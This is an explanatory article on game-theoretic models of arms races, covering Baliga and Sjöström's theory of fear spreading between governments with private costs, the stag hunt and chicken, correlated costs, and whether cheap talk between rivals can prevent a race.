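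The density test also explains where the single outcome comes from. If the density is always below 1/(d − µ), the costs must cover a range wider than d − µ, which is the width of the band of coordination types between µ and d. Some types must therefore fall outside the band and have a dominant strategy. If they are all hawks, fear spreads unopposed and everyone arms. If they are all doves, as in the fourth row, reassurance spreads unopposed and everyone refrains. Baliga and Sjöström assumed in an earlier draft of the theorem that both hawks and doves exist, but their 2009 version covers all these cases.

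A coordination game can unravel towards peace by the same logic that makes it unravel towards war. Whether it does depends on which extreme types of rival a government thinks it might face.

Baliga and Sjöström also consider two governments with different reputations, and find that the more peaceful one may arm at a cost that would deter the other. Suppose one government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.25, and the other's anywhere from 0.04 to 1.29, so the second is generally more reluctant to arm. In equilibrium, the first arms if its cost is below 0.136, and the second if its cost is below 0.154. If both have a cost of 0.145, only the second arms, because it has more to fear from its rival. The second is still less likely to arm overall, at 9 per cent against 11 per cent, because its cost is less likely to be low.

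The idea that variety among players favours a single outcome also applies to games other than arms races. *On Payoff Heterogeneity in Games with Strategic Complementarities* discusses two earlier models in which players choose between two actions, and attributes the same effect to weaker feedback between their choices. *Independence, Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* drops the requirement that one player's action makes the same action more attractive to others. Sufficient variety still leaves one equilibrium if a player's private information reveals little enough about its opponents' information.

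### When rivals' costs move together

In the examples so far, each government's cost of arming is independent of its rival's. But if both pay the same price for steel, a government that finds arming cheap should suspect that its rival does too.

The standard way to study this is a global game, in which chance picks a game from some class and each player sees the payoffs with a small error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that, in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to nothing. In a symmetric game, an action is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to take either action, according to lecture notes from MIT.

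When the two players' payoffs differ, one compares what they would lose by deserting each equilibrium alone. In the arming game, a state that deserts mutual arming loses d − c, and one that deserts mutual restraint loses c − µ. Mutual arming is risk dominant if the product of the first pair of losses is the larger:

(d − c₁)(d − c₂) > (c₁ − µ)(c₂ − µ).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves c₁ + c₂ < d + µ. With d = 1 and µ = 0.05, arming is risk dominant if the two costs total less than 1.05. Two states with costs of 0.4 each should therefore arm, and two with costs of 0.6 each should refrain, although both pairs would prefer mutual restraint.

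The elimination argument explains why an equal chance matters. Suppose a common cost may lie anywhere from 0 to 1.25, and each government's own cost differs from it by at most 0.005. (In the original model, players do not know even their own payoffs exactly. Baliga and Sjöström assume that they do, and get the same result.) A government with a cost of 0.051 has a cost slightly too high to be a hawk. Its rival's cost may be slightly higher or lower, so the rival has about a 40 per cent chance of being a hawk, which is enough to make the government arm. Governments with slightly higher costs can now expect almost half of their possible rivals to arm, so they arm too. The doves start a similar process from the high end of the cost range.

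The two processes meet at a cutoff where a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be above or below it, so the cost of arming at the cutoff must be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525. Governments with lower costs arm and those with higher costs refrain, however many hawks or doves there are in the population.

This contagion spreads differently from the one with independent costs, where even a government with a cost of 0.7 faces some direct risk of meeting a hawk. Here a government with a cost of 0.4 knows that its rival's cost is between 0.39 and 0.41, so the rival cannot be a hawk. But a rival at 0.39 would have to consider one at 0.38, which would have to consider one at 0.37, and so on down to 0.05. That takes at least 35 steps of reasoning about the other side's reasoning, and a cabinet may not reason that far.

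Correlation can therefore reverse the prediction for the same pair of governments. Two governments with costs of 0.6 both arm when costs are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 0.8, but they can refrain if their costs are almost perfectly correlated. They are certain to refrain only if costs above d are possible, because without doves, universal arming is an equilibrium at any level of correlation. A fairer comparison allows costs up to 1.01 in both cases. The two governments then arm if costs are independent, because the cutoff is 0.842, and refrain if costs are almost perfectly correlated, because the cutoff falls to 0.525.

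Correlation between two governments' costs of arming can make them more likely to arm. When costs range from 0 to 1.25 and are independent, governments arm if their costs are below 0.208, so two governments with costs of 0.4 refrain. Almost perfect correlation raises this cutoff to 0.525, and the same two governments arm. This happens when doves are plentiful, because correlation makes a government with low costs less likely to face one. Correlation favours peace when doves are scarce, because it assures a reluctant government that its rival is reluctant too.

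### Two kinds of small doubt

Harsanyi's theorem and the theory of global games seem to contradict each other. Each adds slight uncertainty to a game with known payoffs, but both equilibria survive in Harsanyi's version and only one survives in a global game.

The difference lies in what the players knew before they learned their own costs. When everyone knows that costs lie between 0.39 and 0.41, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, no player has to consider beliefs about costs outside that range. In the global game, a government with a cost of 0.4 is just as sure that its rival's cost is within 0.01 of its own. But it cannot be sure what its rival thinks it believes, and after enough steps of reasoning about each other's beliefs, the possible costs include those of hawks or doves. Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, credits van Damme and Carlsson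 with showing that both results come from one family of games. A small individual component in payoffs gives the global-games result if there is also an uncertain common component, and Harsanyi's result if there is none.

Large independent differences in cost and close correlation between costs each leave one equilibrium, and Baliga and Sjöström credit the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin with clarifying why. Each of two governments in the same position estimates the probability that its rival has a lower cost than its own. If that probability rises steeply with the government's own cost, expectations can reinforce themselves and several equilibria are possible. If it rises slowly, there is only one. It rises slowly when costs are very spread out, because the rival's cost is unlikely to fall within any small range. It also rises slowly when costs are closely correlated, because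 a government with a higher cost expects its rival's cost to be higher too, so the probability stays near one half.

The 2009 theorem covers both cases. Write F(x | y) for the probability that the rival's cost is at most x when one's own is y. Let F₁ be the rate at which this changes with x, and F₂ the rate at which it changes with y. The condition for a single equilibrium is

F₁ + F₂ < 1/(d − µ).

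When costs are independent, F₂ is zero and only the density test remains. When they are correlated, F₂ is negative, because a government with a higher cost expects its rival's cost to be higher too. Correlation concentrates the rival's likely costs near the government's own, which makes F₁ larger, but it also makes F₂ more negative, so its overall effect is ambiguous. As the correlation becomes almost perfect, the two terms cancel.

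Ui worked out the trade-off for normally distributed payoffs. In the arming game with d = 1 and µ = 0.05, the condition sets a minimum standard deviation for costs.

| Correlation between the two costs | Standard deviation that ensures one equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.38 |
| 0.5 | above 0.22 |
| 0.9 | above 0.09 |
| 0.99 | above 0.03 |

These figures assume that each government knows its own payoffs. If both see only a noisy reading of payoffs they share, a low correlation between the readings suggests that they are poor, and a sensible government gives them less weight. Ui shows that at a correlation of 0.1 the standard deviation must then be ten times as large. At a correlation close to zero, no realistic amount of variation is enough.

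Baliga and Sjöström doubt that the limit studied in global games describes many conflicts, because in that limit each side is almost certain of the other's payoffs. Their objection applies more to governments, whose private motives are usually obscure to outsiders, than to savers worried about a single bank, since the same fact matters most to all the savers. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions, but with larger groups the surviving outcome may depend on fine details of the errors in players' information.

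### Gaps that fear cannot cross

The models also differ in how many types they allow. Baliga and Sjöström attribute the lack of contagion in Kydd's model of greedy states and security seekers to its small number of types. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who also use two types, find a similar all-or-nothing threshold for mistrust.

Contagion can occur even with a finite number of types. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely types, with costs of 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.775, and only the first is a hawk. The 6.25 per cent chance of meeting the hawk raises the cutoff to 0.109, so the second type arms too. The chance of meeting either of these two leads the third to arm, and eventually all sixteen do.

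But a finite list always leaves a gap between the hawks and the next type, so if hawks are rare enough, fear of them does not lead any other type to arm. In this example the next type has a cost of 0.075 and arms from fear of hawks only if hawks make up at least 2.6 per cent of types. If they are rarer, an equilibrium exists in which only hawks arm.

Gaps further up can have the same effect. In the earlier example, costs were spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and everyone armed. If all types between 0.1 and 0.3 are removed, the types below 0.1 make up a sixth of those that remain, and fear of them raises the cutoff to 0.208. Nobody has a cost between 0.1 and 0.208, so the contagion stops. The other five-sixths of governments can safely refrain, even though the share of hawks has risen from 6.25 to 8.3 per cent.

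The choice between a few types and a continuum therefore matters a good deal, but it is hard to settle by looking at real governments. A continuum seems the better description if leaders' motives vary by degrees. If states divide into revolutionary powers and satisfied ones, a model with two types may be more accurate, and in that model a small risk of aggression is not enough to start an arms race between peaceful states.

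### When governments disagree about the odds

All these results assume that both governments know the distribution of costs and that each knows the other knows it, which game theorists call a common prior. This is a demanding assumption for rivals with different histories and intelligence services. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that the probability of a bad type can be whatever the other side believes, correct or not, as long as both sides know what that belief is.

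The elimination argument can still work when the two governments hold different beliefs about each other's costs, as long as it is common knowledge that neither is too optimistic. Suppose one government thinks its rival's costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, and the other thinks its own rival's costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. Both beliefs satisfy the multiplier condition. If it is common knowledge that they do, each round of reasoning still raises both cutoffs, and everyone arms.

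Optimism on one side can be enough to make a race no longer certain. Suppose the first government believes that low costs are rare, with F(c) = (c/0.8)², while the second still believes that costs are evenly spread from 0 to 0.8. If each knows what the other believes, there is an equilibrium in which the first government arms when its cost is below about 0.08 and the second when its cost is below about 0.15. The second government fears its rival more, but its threshold stays low because it knows that its rival is not much afraid of it.

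The result is worse if neither government knows that they disagree. The optimistic government may assume that the other shares its optimism and choose not to arm. The pessimistic one may assume that the other shares its pessimism and arm because it believes a race has already begun. Both reason correctly from their own premises, but the optimist ends up unarmed against an armed rival that would have preferred peace.

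Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list a related criticism among recent objections to global games, which is that a unique equilibrium depends on how precise players' private information is relative to public information. Market prices, for instance, are visible to everyone and can help players coordinate, which brings back multiple equilibria. Outsiders rarely know what the relevant private signals are, let alone how precise they are. Baliga and Sjöström reply that the objection about public information does not affect their model, because players' types are independent and so there is no hidden common fact for public news to reveal.

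Even if rivals start with the same beliefs, their beliefs may later come to differ. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in a repeated version of their game, two normal players eventually recognise each other as normal and settle on peace if each knows how the other perceived its past actions. If those perceptions are private, a player cannot tell whether its rival saw a peaceful act as a hostile one. The two may then hold different views of how much trust is left between them, and conflict can become permanent or return in cycles.

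## When a rival's arming deters instead of provokes

The contagion relies on strategic complements, meaning that expecting a rival to arm is a reason to arm. In some conflicts, it is a reason not to. Suppose two states claim the same empty stretch of border. If only one sends soldiers, it gets the land with little difficulty. If both do, war could easily break out. Unless the land is worth that risk, each state wants to send soldiers only if the other doesn't.

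The arming game covers this case when µ is larger than d. Swapping their values in the first example gives µ = 1 and d = 0.05, with c still at 0.4.

| | Rival arms | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Refrain** | −0.05 | 0 |

In this case, a state that expects its rival to arm does better by refraining, and one that expects restraint does better by arming. In each of the two stable outcomes, one state arms and the other refrains. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Arming is a strategic substitute here, meaning that a rival's arming makes it less attractive. A laggard that drops out of a technology race may be responding to the same incentive.

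Hawks are now the types with costs below d, and doves are those with costs above µ. Baliga and Sjöström call the types in between opportunists, since they want to do the opposite of what their rival does.

### Fear on one side, boldness on the other

Chicken also produces a spiral when costs are private, but it is a different kind of spiral. Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.25, so that 4 per cent of types are hawks and 20 per cent are doves. A government that thinks its rival will arm with probability p will arm if its own cost is below 1 − 0.95p, so the cutoff falls as p rises.

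A government with a cost of 0.98 would arm if it were sure its rival would not. But the 4 per cent chance of meeting a hawk lowers the cutoff above which governments back down to 0.962, so it does not arm. A government with a cost of 0.2 does arm, because it knows that at least a fifth of its possible rivals are doves, which keeps the cutoff at 0.24 or higher. Once all types below 0.24 are certain to arm, the chance of facing an armed rival is at least 19 per cent, so every type above 0.818 backs down. Because those types back down, types with costs up to 0.379 arm as well.

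| Round | Certain to arm | Certain to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c below 0.050 | c above 1.000 |
| 2 | c below 0.240 | c above 0.962 |
| 3 | c below 0.269 | c above 0.818 |
| 4 | c below 0.379 | c above 0.796 |
| 5 | c below 0.395 | c above 0.712 |
| 10 | c below 0.532 | c above 0.612 |
| 20 | c below 0.566 | c above 0.571 |

The cutoff between the two groups is a cost of 0.568, and 45 per cent of types arm. Exactly one government arms in about half of all pairs, and neither does in 30 per cent. In 21 per cent both arm, each having hoped that the other would not.

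Hawks matter much less in chicken than in the stag hunt. If d falls to zero there are no hawks, yet 44 per cent of types still arm because they hope to face an unarmed rival. Without doves, some types still don't arm, because if all the opportunists armed, each would be better off refraining. With costs from 0 to 0.97, every type arms in the stag hunt, but only 52 per cent do in chicken.

For independent costs, the 2009 test for a single equilibrium is the same as before with µ and d exchanged: the density of costs must be below 1/(µ − d). Correlation changes the test. In the stag hunt it made the term F₂ negative, which partly offset the rise in F₁. In chicken the sign of F₂ changes, and the condition is

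F₁ − F₂ < 1/(µ − d),

so correlation now makes it harder to satisfy. The spiral needs reluctant governments to fear hawks and bold ones to count on doves. When costs are closely correlated, each expects a rival much like itself, and neither has much reason to do so.

Baliga and Sjöström need a second, similar condition to exclude some odder equilibria. In these, a government with a low cost of arming may infer that its rival's cost is low too, expect it to arm, and back down, while a government with a higher cost may expect a milder rival and arm. In their example, each government's cost is the sum of a shared component and a private one, both evenly distributed. With µ − d = 0.95, a single equilibrium is guaranteed if the private component can exceed 1.9 in either direction. If it always stays within about 0.12 in either direction, and neither side is known to be more hostile, there are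 several equilibria. Two very similar rivals may both know that one of them should yield but not know which.

### What a reputation for hostility does

A publicly known difference in hostility can determine which government yields. In the earlier example, the more hostile government's cost of arming ranged from 0 to 1.25 and the milder one's from 0.04 to 1.29. In the stag hunt, the milder government armed at higher costs than its rival. In chicken, the more hostile government arms at costs up to 0.640, and the milder one only at costs up to 0.513. If both have a cost of 0.6, only the one with the more hostile reputation arms.

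The table compares this with the case in which both governments' costs range from 0 to 1.25.

| Share of types that arm | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Either government, equal reputations | 17% | 45% |
| More hostile government | 11% | 51% |
| Milder government | 9% | 38% |

When one government becomes known as slightly milder, both arm less often in the stag hunt. In chicken, its rival takes advantage and arms more often, so a government has a reason to build a fierce reputation. In a stag hunt, that reputation would frighten its rival into arming and leave both worse off.

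The effect is extreme when costs are closely correlated. If the private components are at most 0.01 in either direction, a known difference of more than 0.02 leaves a single equilibrium. The milder government then arms only if it is a hawk, and the more hostile one arms unless it is a dove. The milder side's opportunists with costs just above d know that their rival's cost is below d, which makes it a hawk, so they don't arm. This makes the rival's opportunists more willing to arm, which in turn deters the milder side's opportunists with the next-lowest costs.

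### Spirals, deterrence and the two world wars

Writers often present World War I as a spiral of hostility that nobody wanted, and World War II as a failure to deter aggression that Hitler had planned. Baliga and Sjöström quote a textbook by the political scientist Joseph Nye on this contrast. The first account fits a stag hunt and the second fits a game of chicken, though the account of World War I is disputed. The historian Fritz Fischer, for example, argued that Germany had expansionist aims.

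*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout from a 2017 course on American foreign policy, explains how the two accounts lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, one state punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The target becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse, the first state concludes that it was too lenient, and a minor dispute grows into a war, so the remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, and its rival infers that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far, so the remedy is to stand firm from the start.

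Both models in the handout depend on governments misjudging each other, whereas every government in the games correctly expects how each type will behave. The two games still lead to different advice. In the examples above, a rival with a cost of 0.4 that was certain the other side would show restraint would do the same in the stag hunt but arm in chicken. If it was certain the other side would arm, it would arm in the stag hunt but back down in chicken.

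To identify which game two states are playing, an observer therefore has to know what the rival would have done if it had expected something else. The observer cannot tell this from the rival's weapons alone, because a frightened government and an opportunist may build the same ones. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Britain faced this difficulty twice. In 1912 it sought a naval understanding with Germany, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, which the Germans rejected. In 1935 Britain tried much the same approach and obtained a treaty limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet. The British knew that Hitler's military strength was hard to assess but thought the risk worth taking, although he had no intention of keeping the agreement.

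The handout lists several useful questions, starting with whether the other state wants more than it has asked for and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. A state that knows it is the aggressor will read a concession as weakness, while an aggressor that believes it is the injured party may see firmness as an unprovoked attack. The handout puts Wilhelmine Germany in the second group. Its other questions are whether the state's demands are legitimate, how strong the state is, and whether conceding would give it the means to take more.

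*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives the two games from a dispute over land. Each state can send troops to claim part of what the other holds. If only one sends troops, the other must concede or fight at a disadvantage. If both do, they fight on equal terms. The game has strategic complements when fighting does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and strategic substitutes otherwise.

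Suppose two equally strong states each hold half the territory, and the value of a share is its square root, so losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 5 per cent of the value of the whole territory, and moving first raises the chance of victory from 50 to 90 per cent, challenges are complements. They become substitutes if the reduction rises to 30 per cent, or if moving first raises the chance only to 60 per cent.

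Baliga and Sjöström think this fits the view of the Cold War as a series of games of chicken. But in their model, a passive state can always avoid a fight by conceding. They note that if surprise attacks led directly to war, great harm from conflict and a large first-mover advantage could together make the two states' actions strategic complements instead. So an observer would also need to know whether a state can still concede after its rival moves first.

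The 2004 theorem cannot settle the dispute between the two accounts. Baliga and Sjöström say in a footnote that they assume the first one, that mutual distrust is the likely cause of war. They build this assumption into the payoffs by setting every type's cost below d, so arming by one side can never scare the other into restraint. A deterrence theorist might also say that an arms race prevents war by making it too damaging to start. The model cannot test that claim because the game ends once the weapons have been built and includes no decision to go to war.

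### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model two groups with fixed stocks of weapons that choose in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, they enjoy the benefits of peace and face the same choice again. If either attacks, war begins, and each group's payoff depends on who struck first.

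P is the value of lasting peace, A is the payoff from a surprise attack, B is the payoff when both sides attack at once, and V is the payoff to the victim of a surprise attack. If everyone knows the payoffs exactly, peace can last as long as P is at least A, so only the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour matters. The paper calls this the predatory motive. More destructive weapons make every kind of war worse, so they lower A and always favour peace.

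The result changes if each group has its own slightly noisy estimate of the benefits of peace, as in a global game. A group can then no longer be sure that its neighbour will stay peaceful, so it also has to consider what it would lose by being caught off guard. For equally armed groups, peace survives only if

P − A > B − V.

The right-hand side is the preemptive motive, the gain from attacking rather than waiting when the rival attacks. Weapons can increase this gain by hurting the victim of a surprise attack more than they hurt anyone else. The invented payoffs below show this with P = 10.

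| Weapons | A | B | V | P − A | B − V | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 5 | 2 | −4 | 5 | 6 | No |
| Extremely destructive | −19 | −19.5 | −20 | 29 | 0.5 | Yes |

Moving from light to intermediate weapons makes attacking a peaceful neighbour less tempting but waiting more dangerous, and the second effect is larger. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this could reconcile two widely held views: that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct fighting in the Cold War, and that semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their result for nuclear weapons assumes that the motive to preempt shrinks to its minimum as arsenals grow. That assumption is reasonable if both sides would be destroyed whoever struck first, but not if a first strike could disarm the victim.

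They also found that unequal strength can help keep the peace. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker one would gain little by launching one, so neither has much reason to strike preemptively. But the weaker group must keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. Without the noise in the groups' estimates, inequality only increases the stronger side's temptation to attack.

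### When states arm first and decide on war later

Chassang and Padro i Miquel take each side's weapons as given, but in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) let two states choose their arms simultaneously, observe each other's choice and then decide whether to fight. When the cost of war is moderate, the states must vary their arms unpredictably, and there is some chance of war in every period. If they always matched each other's arsenals and stayed at peace, either could save money by cutting its own slightly without becoming worth attacking.

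Every equilibrium in this middle range includes three kinds of arms level. States at the low "dove" level never attack but are sometimes attacked. States at the high "hawk" level sometimes attack but are never attacked. The "deterrent" levels in between would be wasteful against a dove but are enough to stop a hawk from attacking. Making arms more effective makes war less frequent, because the two sides' choices offset each other more often, although states may spend more on weapons.

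Arms in that model last for only one period. In Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), they accumulate. In each period, two states each choose whether to add a unit of arms, see the other's choice and then decide whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none.

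If attackers need a three-to-one advantage, one unit each is enough to deter attack, since a second unit would give either side only a two-to-one advantage. If they need two to one, the race stops at two units each, and if they need only 1.1 to one, it continues to eleven each. In each case the race ends in peace because both sides have armed. In a version where the chance of victory rises gradually with relative strength, the states may fight at the outset if building up to a stable level would cost too much.

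Fearon also pairs a "greedy" state that values conquest with a "security seeker" that does not. The security seeker wants an army to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to pay for an army it won't be able to use. Neither state's choice is predictable in equilibrium. If the security seeker builds and the greedy state does not, the race ends peacefully, but if the greedy state builds alone, it attacks or extorts concessions. The security seeker builds more on average, so the more heavily armed state is often the one with no desire for conquest. In this version each state knows which kind of rival it faces, whereas the race in the 2004 model depends on neither state knowing this.

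## Whether unenforceable talk can prevent the race

If two governments arm only because each fears what the other may want, they might be able to stop by talking. Each could announce that it wants peace, or they could sign a treaty limiting their weapons. But no world court enforces such treaties, so a government that signs one can still arm. Game theorists call messages like these cheap talk, because sending them uses no resources and binds nobody.

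The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement of this kind is worthless in some stag hunts. Charness (2000) reprints his example in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. The table gives the payoffs to the player that chooses the row, with the two actions relabelled as arming and refraining.

| | Rival arms | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | 7 | 8 |
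| **Refrain** | 0 | 9 |

Both players like mutual restraint best, but restraint is risky, and a player should choose it only if it is at least 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will also refrain. Even a player that intends to arm will promise restraint, because it gets 8 if the other side refrains and 7 if the other side arms. Aumann therefore concluded that an agreement to refrain "conveys no information about what the players will do".

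The economists Farrell and Rabin recognized that Aumann's objection had force but suspected that talk would work anyway. Charness considers both views internally consistent. A player that expects its rival to believe its promise does best to keep it, since that yields a payoff of 9 rather than 8, and a player that expects disbelief does best to arm. Farrell thought the objection was compelling if a player decides what to do before it decides what to say, but less clearly so if it speaks first.

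The same objection applies to the arming game. A government gains from its rival's restraint whether it arms itself (a gain of µ) or not (a gain of d). Hidden types make the problem worse, because a dominant-strategy hawk would break a promise not to arm even if it were certain that its rival would keep the same promise. Messages can stop the contagion only if they change what governments believe about each other, which they cannot do if every type sends the same message.

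### Why a simple code fails

Governments could try to avoid a race with a code in which those with arming costs below some threshold say Hawk and the rest say Dove. (Capital letters distinguish the messages from the types.) But a government that says Hawk reveals that its cost is low, so its rival will want to arm in self-defence. Low-cost governments would therefore rather say Dove, unless that message also fails to prevent a race. Baliga and Sjöström prove in their Theorem A1 that, under the multiplier condition, every code of this kind ends in a race with certainty.

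The proof also has to rule out a reversed code, in which the message "Hawk" reassures and "Dove" alarms. Let ĉ be the threshold, and suppose that some governments sometimes refrain from arming.

1. If both governments say Hawk, each knows that the other's cost is below ĉ. Low costs are now even likelier than before, so the contagion spreads to everyone and both arm.
2. A dominant-strategy hawk will arm in any case, so it sends whichever message makes its rival more likely to refrain. The code requires it to say Hawk, and only a rival that said Dove might then refrain. Such rivals must therefore refrain at least as often when they hear Hawk as when they hear Dove.
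3. They will refrain on hearing Hawk only if some of the governments that say Hawk refrain on hearing Dove. Let p be the probability that they do. It is above 0, but below 1 because hawks always arm.
4. A government whose cost is exactly ĉ must gain equally from either message. If it says Hawk and hears Dove, it prefers to refrain, since its cost is the highest in its group. Dove can be equally attractive only if it would also refrain after saying Dove and hearing Hawk. Every other government that says Dove has a higher cost, so all of them refrain then too.
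5. Let q be the probability that a government refrains after both say Dove. The payoffs of the government at the threshold, combined with the hawk's incentive in step 2, then require

F(ĉ)(1 − p)(d − ĉ) ≤ q(1 − F(ĉ))(µ − ĉ).

The left side is positive, while the right side is zero or negative because step 3 also implies that ĉ is above µ. The inequality is therefore false, and no such code can bring restraint.

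### The code that works

A code can work if the toughest governments send the same message as the mildest. Baliga and Sjöström divide governments into three groups by cost. "Very tough" governments, which include all the dominant-strategy hawks, have costs below a threshold c_L. "Fairly tough" governments have costs between c_L and a higher threshold c_H, and "normal" governments have costs above c_H. The fairly tough say Hawk, and everyone else says Dove. Each government then chooses its action based on both messages.

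| | Rival says Hawk | Rival says Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Says Hawk** | Neither arms | Both arm |
| **Says Dove** | Both arm | Very tough governments arm, normal ones refrain |

Actual hawks thus never send the message Hawk. If two governments both send it, each knows that the other is a coordination type, and both can safely refrain from arming. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, each expects the other to arm, so both arm.

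This answers Aumann's objection because a coordination type wants its rival to refrain but also wants to know what the rival will do, so that it can do the same. Saying Dove makes the rival most likely to refrain but leaves some doubt, because a rival that also says Dove may be normal or very tough. Saying Hawk removes that doubt but leads to a race more often.

Very tough governments will arm regardless, so they care only about how likely the rival is to stay unarmed. Normal governments, the largest group, refrain from arming only if both governments have said "Dove". A very tough government therefore says "Dove" and then arms, which Baliga and Sjöström call an insincere dovish strategy.

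A normal government says Dove sincerely. It finds arming expensive, and saying Hawk would put it in a race with every rival that said Dove. It would rather take a small risk of being the only one unarmed.

A fairly tough government can arm cheaply enough that this risk is not worth taking. It also does not want to say Dove and arm against everyone, because it would pay for weapons even against rivals much like itself. By saying Hawk, it avoids that expense and is never unarmed against an armed rival.

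In most earlier models of cheap talk, following the economists Crawford and Sobel, the types that send the same message are next to each other on the scale. In those models, only one player has private information and only the other acts, so neither has to match the other's action.

### Working out the thresholds

Suppose, as before, that d = 1 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, but that µ is now 3/1120, or about 0.0027. Only 0.33 per cent of governments are dominant-strategy hawks, yet without talk all governments arm.

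A government at the lower threshold gains equally from saying Hawk and from saying Dove and then arming:

[F(c_H) − F(c_L)]c_L = (1 − F(c_H))µ.

The left side is what it saves by saying Hawk, since it doesn't have to arm against fairly tough rivals. The right side is what it gives up, the chance to gain µ from a normal rival that trusts it.

A government at the upper threshold gains equally from saying Hawk and from saying Dove sincerely:

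[1 − 2(F(c_H) − F(c_L))]c_H = F(c_L)d.

Here the left side is the saving on weapons from saying Dove, and the right side is the expected loss to very tough rivals.

The thresholds 0.075 and 0.1 satisfy both equations. With these thresholds, 9.4 per cent of governments are very tough, 3.1 per cent are fairly tough and 87.5 per cent are normal. The next table compares the expected payoffs of one government from each group.

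| Private cost | Say Dove, then arm | Say Hawk | Say Dove, refrain if rival says Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (very tough) | **−0.0377** | −0.0388 | −0.0950 |
| 0.09 (fairly tough) | −0.0877 | **−0.0872** | −0.0966 |
| 0.4 (normal) | −0.3977 | −0.3875 | **−0.1063** |

Each does best by following the strategy that the code assigns to it. Each also does better than it would without talk, when it would lose its cost of arming. Talk reduces the average loss across all types from 0.4 to 0.1.

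Both governments refrain in 76.7 per cent of meetings, nearly always because two normal governments have met. Only one government arms in 16.4 per cent, when a very tough government meets a normal one. Both arm in the other 6.9 per cent.

Few governments say Hawk, but removing them from the Dove group stops the contagion. After both sides say Dove, each thinks there is a 9.7 per cent chance that the other is very tough. That is enough to frighten any government with a cost below 0.0992 into arming. But every government with a cost between 0.075 and 0.1 has said Hawk, so apart from the very tough, no government left in the Dove group has a cost low enough to be frightened into arming.

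### How rare hawks must be

Talk can make restraint almost certain if µ is small enough, according to Theorem 2 in the 2004 paper. If the multiplier condition holds and F can be written as a power series, then for any δ above 0 there is a level of µ below which the game with talk has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium where governments refrain with probability at least 1 − δ. In such an equilibrium, governments revise their beliefs after hearing the messages, and each choice is the best one given those beliefs.

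Without talk, any µ above zero made a race certain, so the theorem removes that discontinuity. But µ may have to be very small for the theorem to apply. The table shows how this kind of equilibrium changes with µ when costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8.

| µ | Hawks | Neither arms | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 94.7% | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.0027 | 0.33% | 76.7% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
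| 0.015 | 1.9% | 56.8% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| 0.05 | 6.25% | 41.4% | 22.2% | 36.4% |

Mutual restraint is about 95 per cent likely only if hawks are as rare as one government in 8,000. Above µ = 0.061, the point at which hawks are 7.6 per cent of types, the equations for the thresholds have no solution and the code no longer works. A mediator who heard each side's message in private might still help, but Baliga and Sjöström left that question to later research.

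### Why governments might not achieve this

In the main example, a normal government has a 9.4 per cent chance of meeting a very tough rival that says Dove and then arms, and this accounts for most of its expected loss. Baliga and Sjöström argue that talk cannot eliminate such deception entirely. A hawk that revealed itself would cause its rival to arm, so hawks must sometimes deceive peaceful governments in any equilibrium where a race is not certain.

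Most of the deceivers, however, would refrain from arming if they were sure that their rivals would too. Only one in 28 of the very tough group is a dominant-strategy hawk. The others break their word because the other side's Dove message may also be false.

The code also relies on fairly tough governments admitting what they are, although they gain very little by it. One with a cost of 0.09 gains only 0.0005 by saying Hawk rather than saying Dove and arming. If sounding hostile lowered their payoff by even 0.001, through lost foreign goodwill or votes at home, every fairly tough government in the example would say Dove instead. A code with other thresholds might still work with that penalty.

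Talk can also lead to other outcomes. If governments ignore all messages, everyone arms. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. The threshold equations also have a second solution. In the example, it puts the thresholds at about 0.0027 and 0.399, so almost half of governments are fairly tough and say Hawk. Very few normal governments meet a deceiver, but often one side says Hawk and the other says Dove, which leads to a race. In just under half of meetings, neither side arms. The average loss is 0.2, twice as large as in the better equilibrium.

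Governments therefore have to agree on what their messages mean before talk can help them. Eliminating dominated strategies was enough to predict the race without talk, but it cannot lead governments to the better equilibrium with talk, because babbling is also an equilibrium. Theorem 2 shows only that talk could prevent the race.

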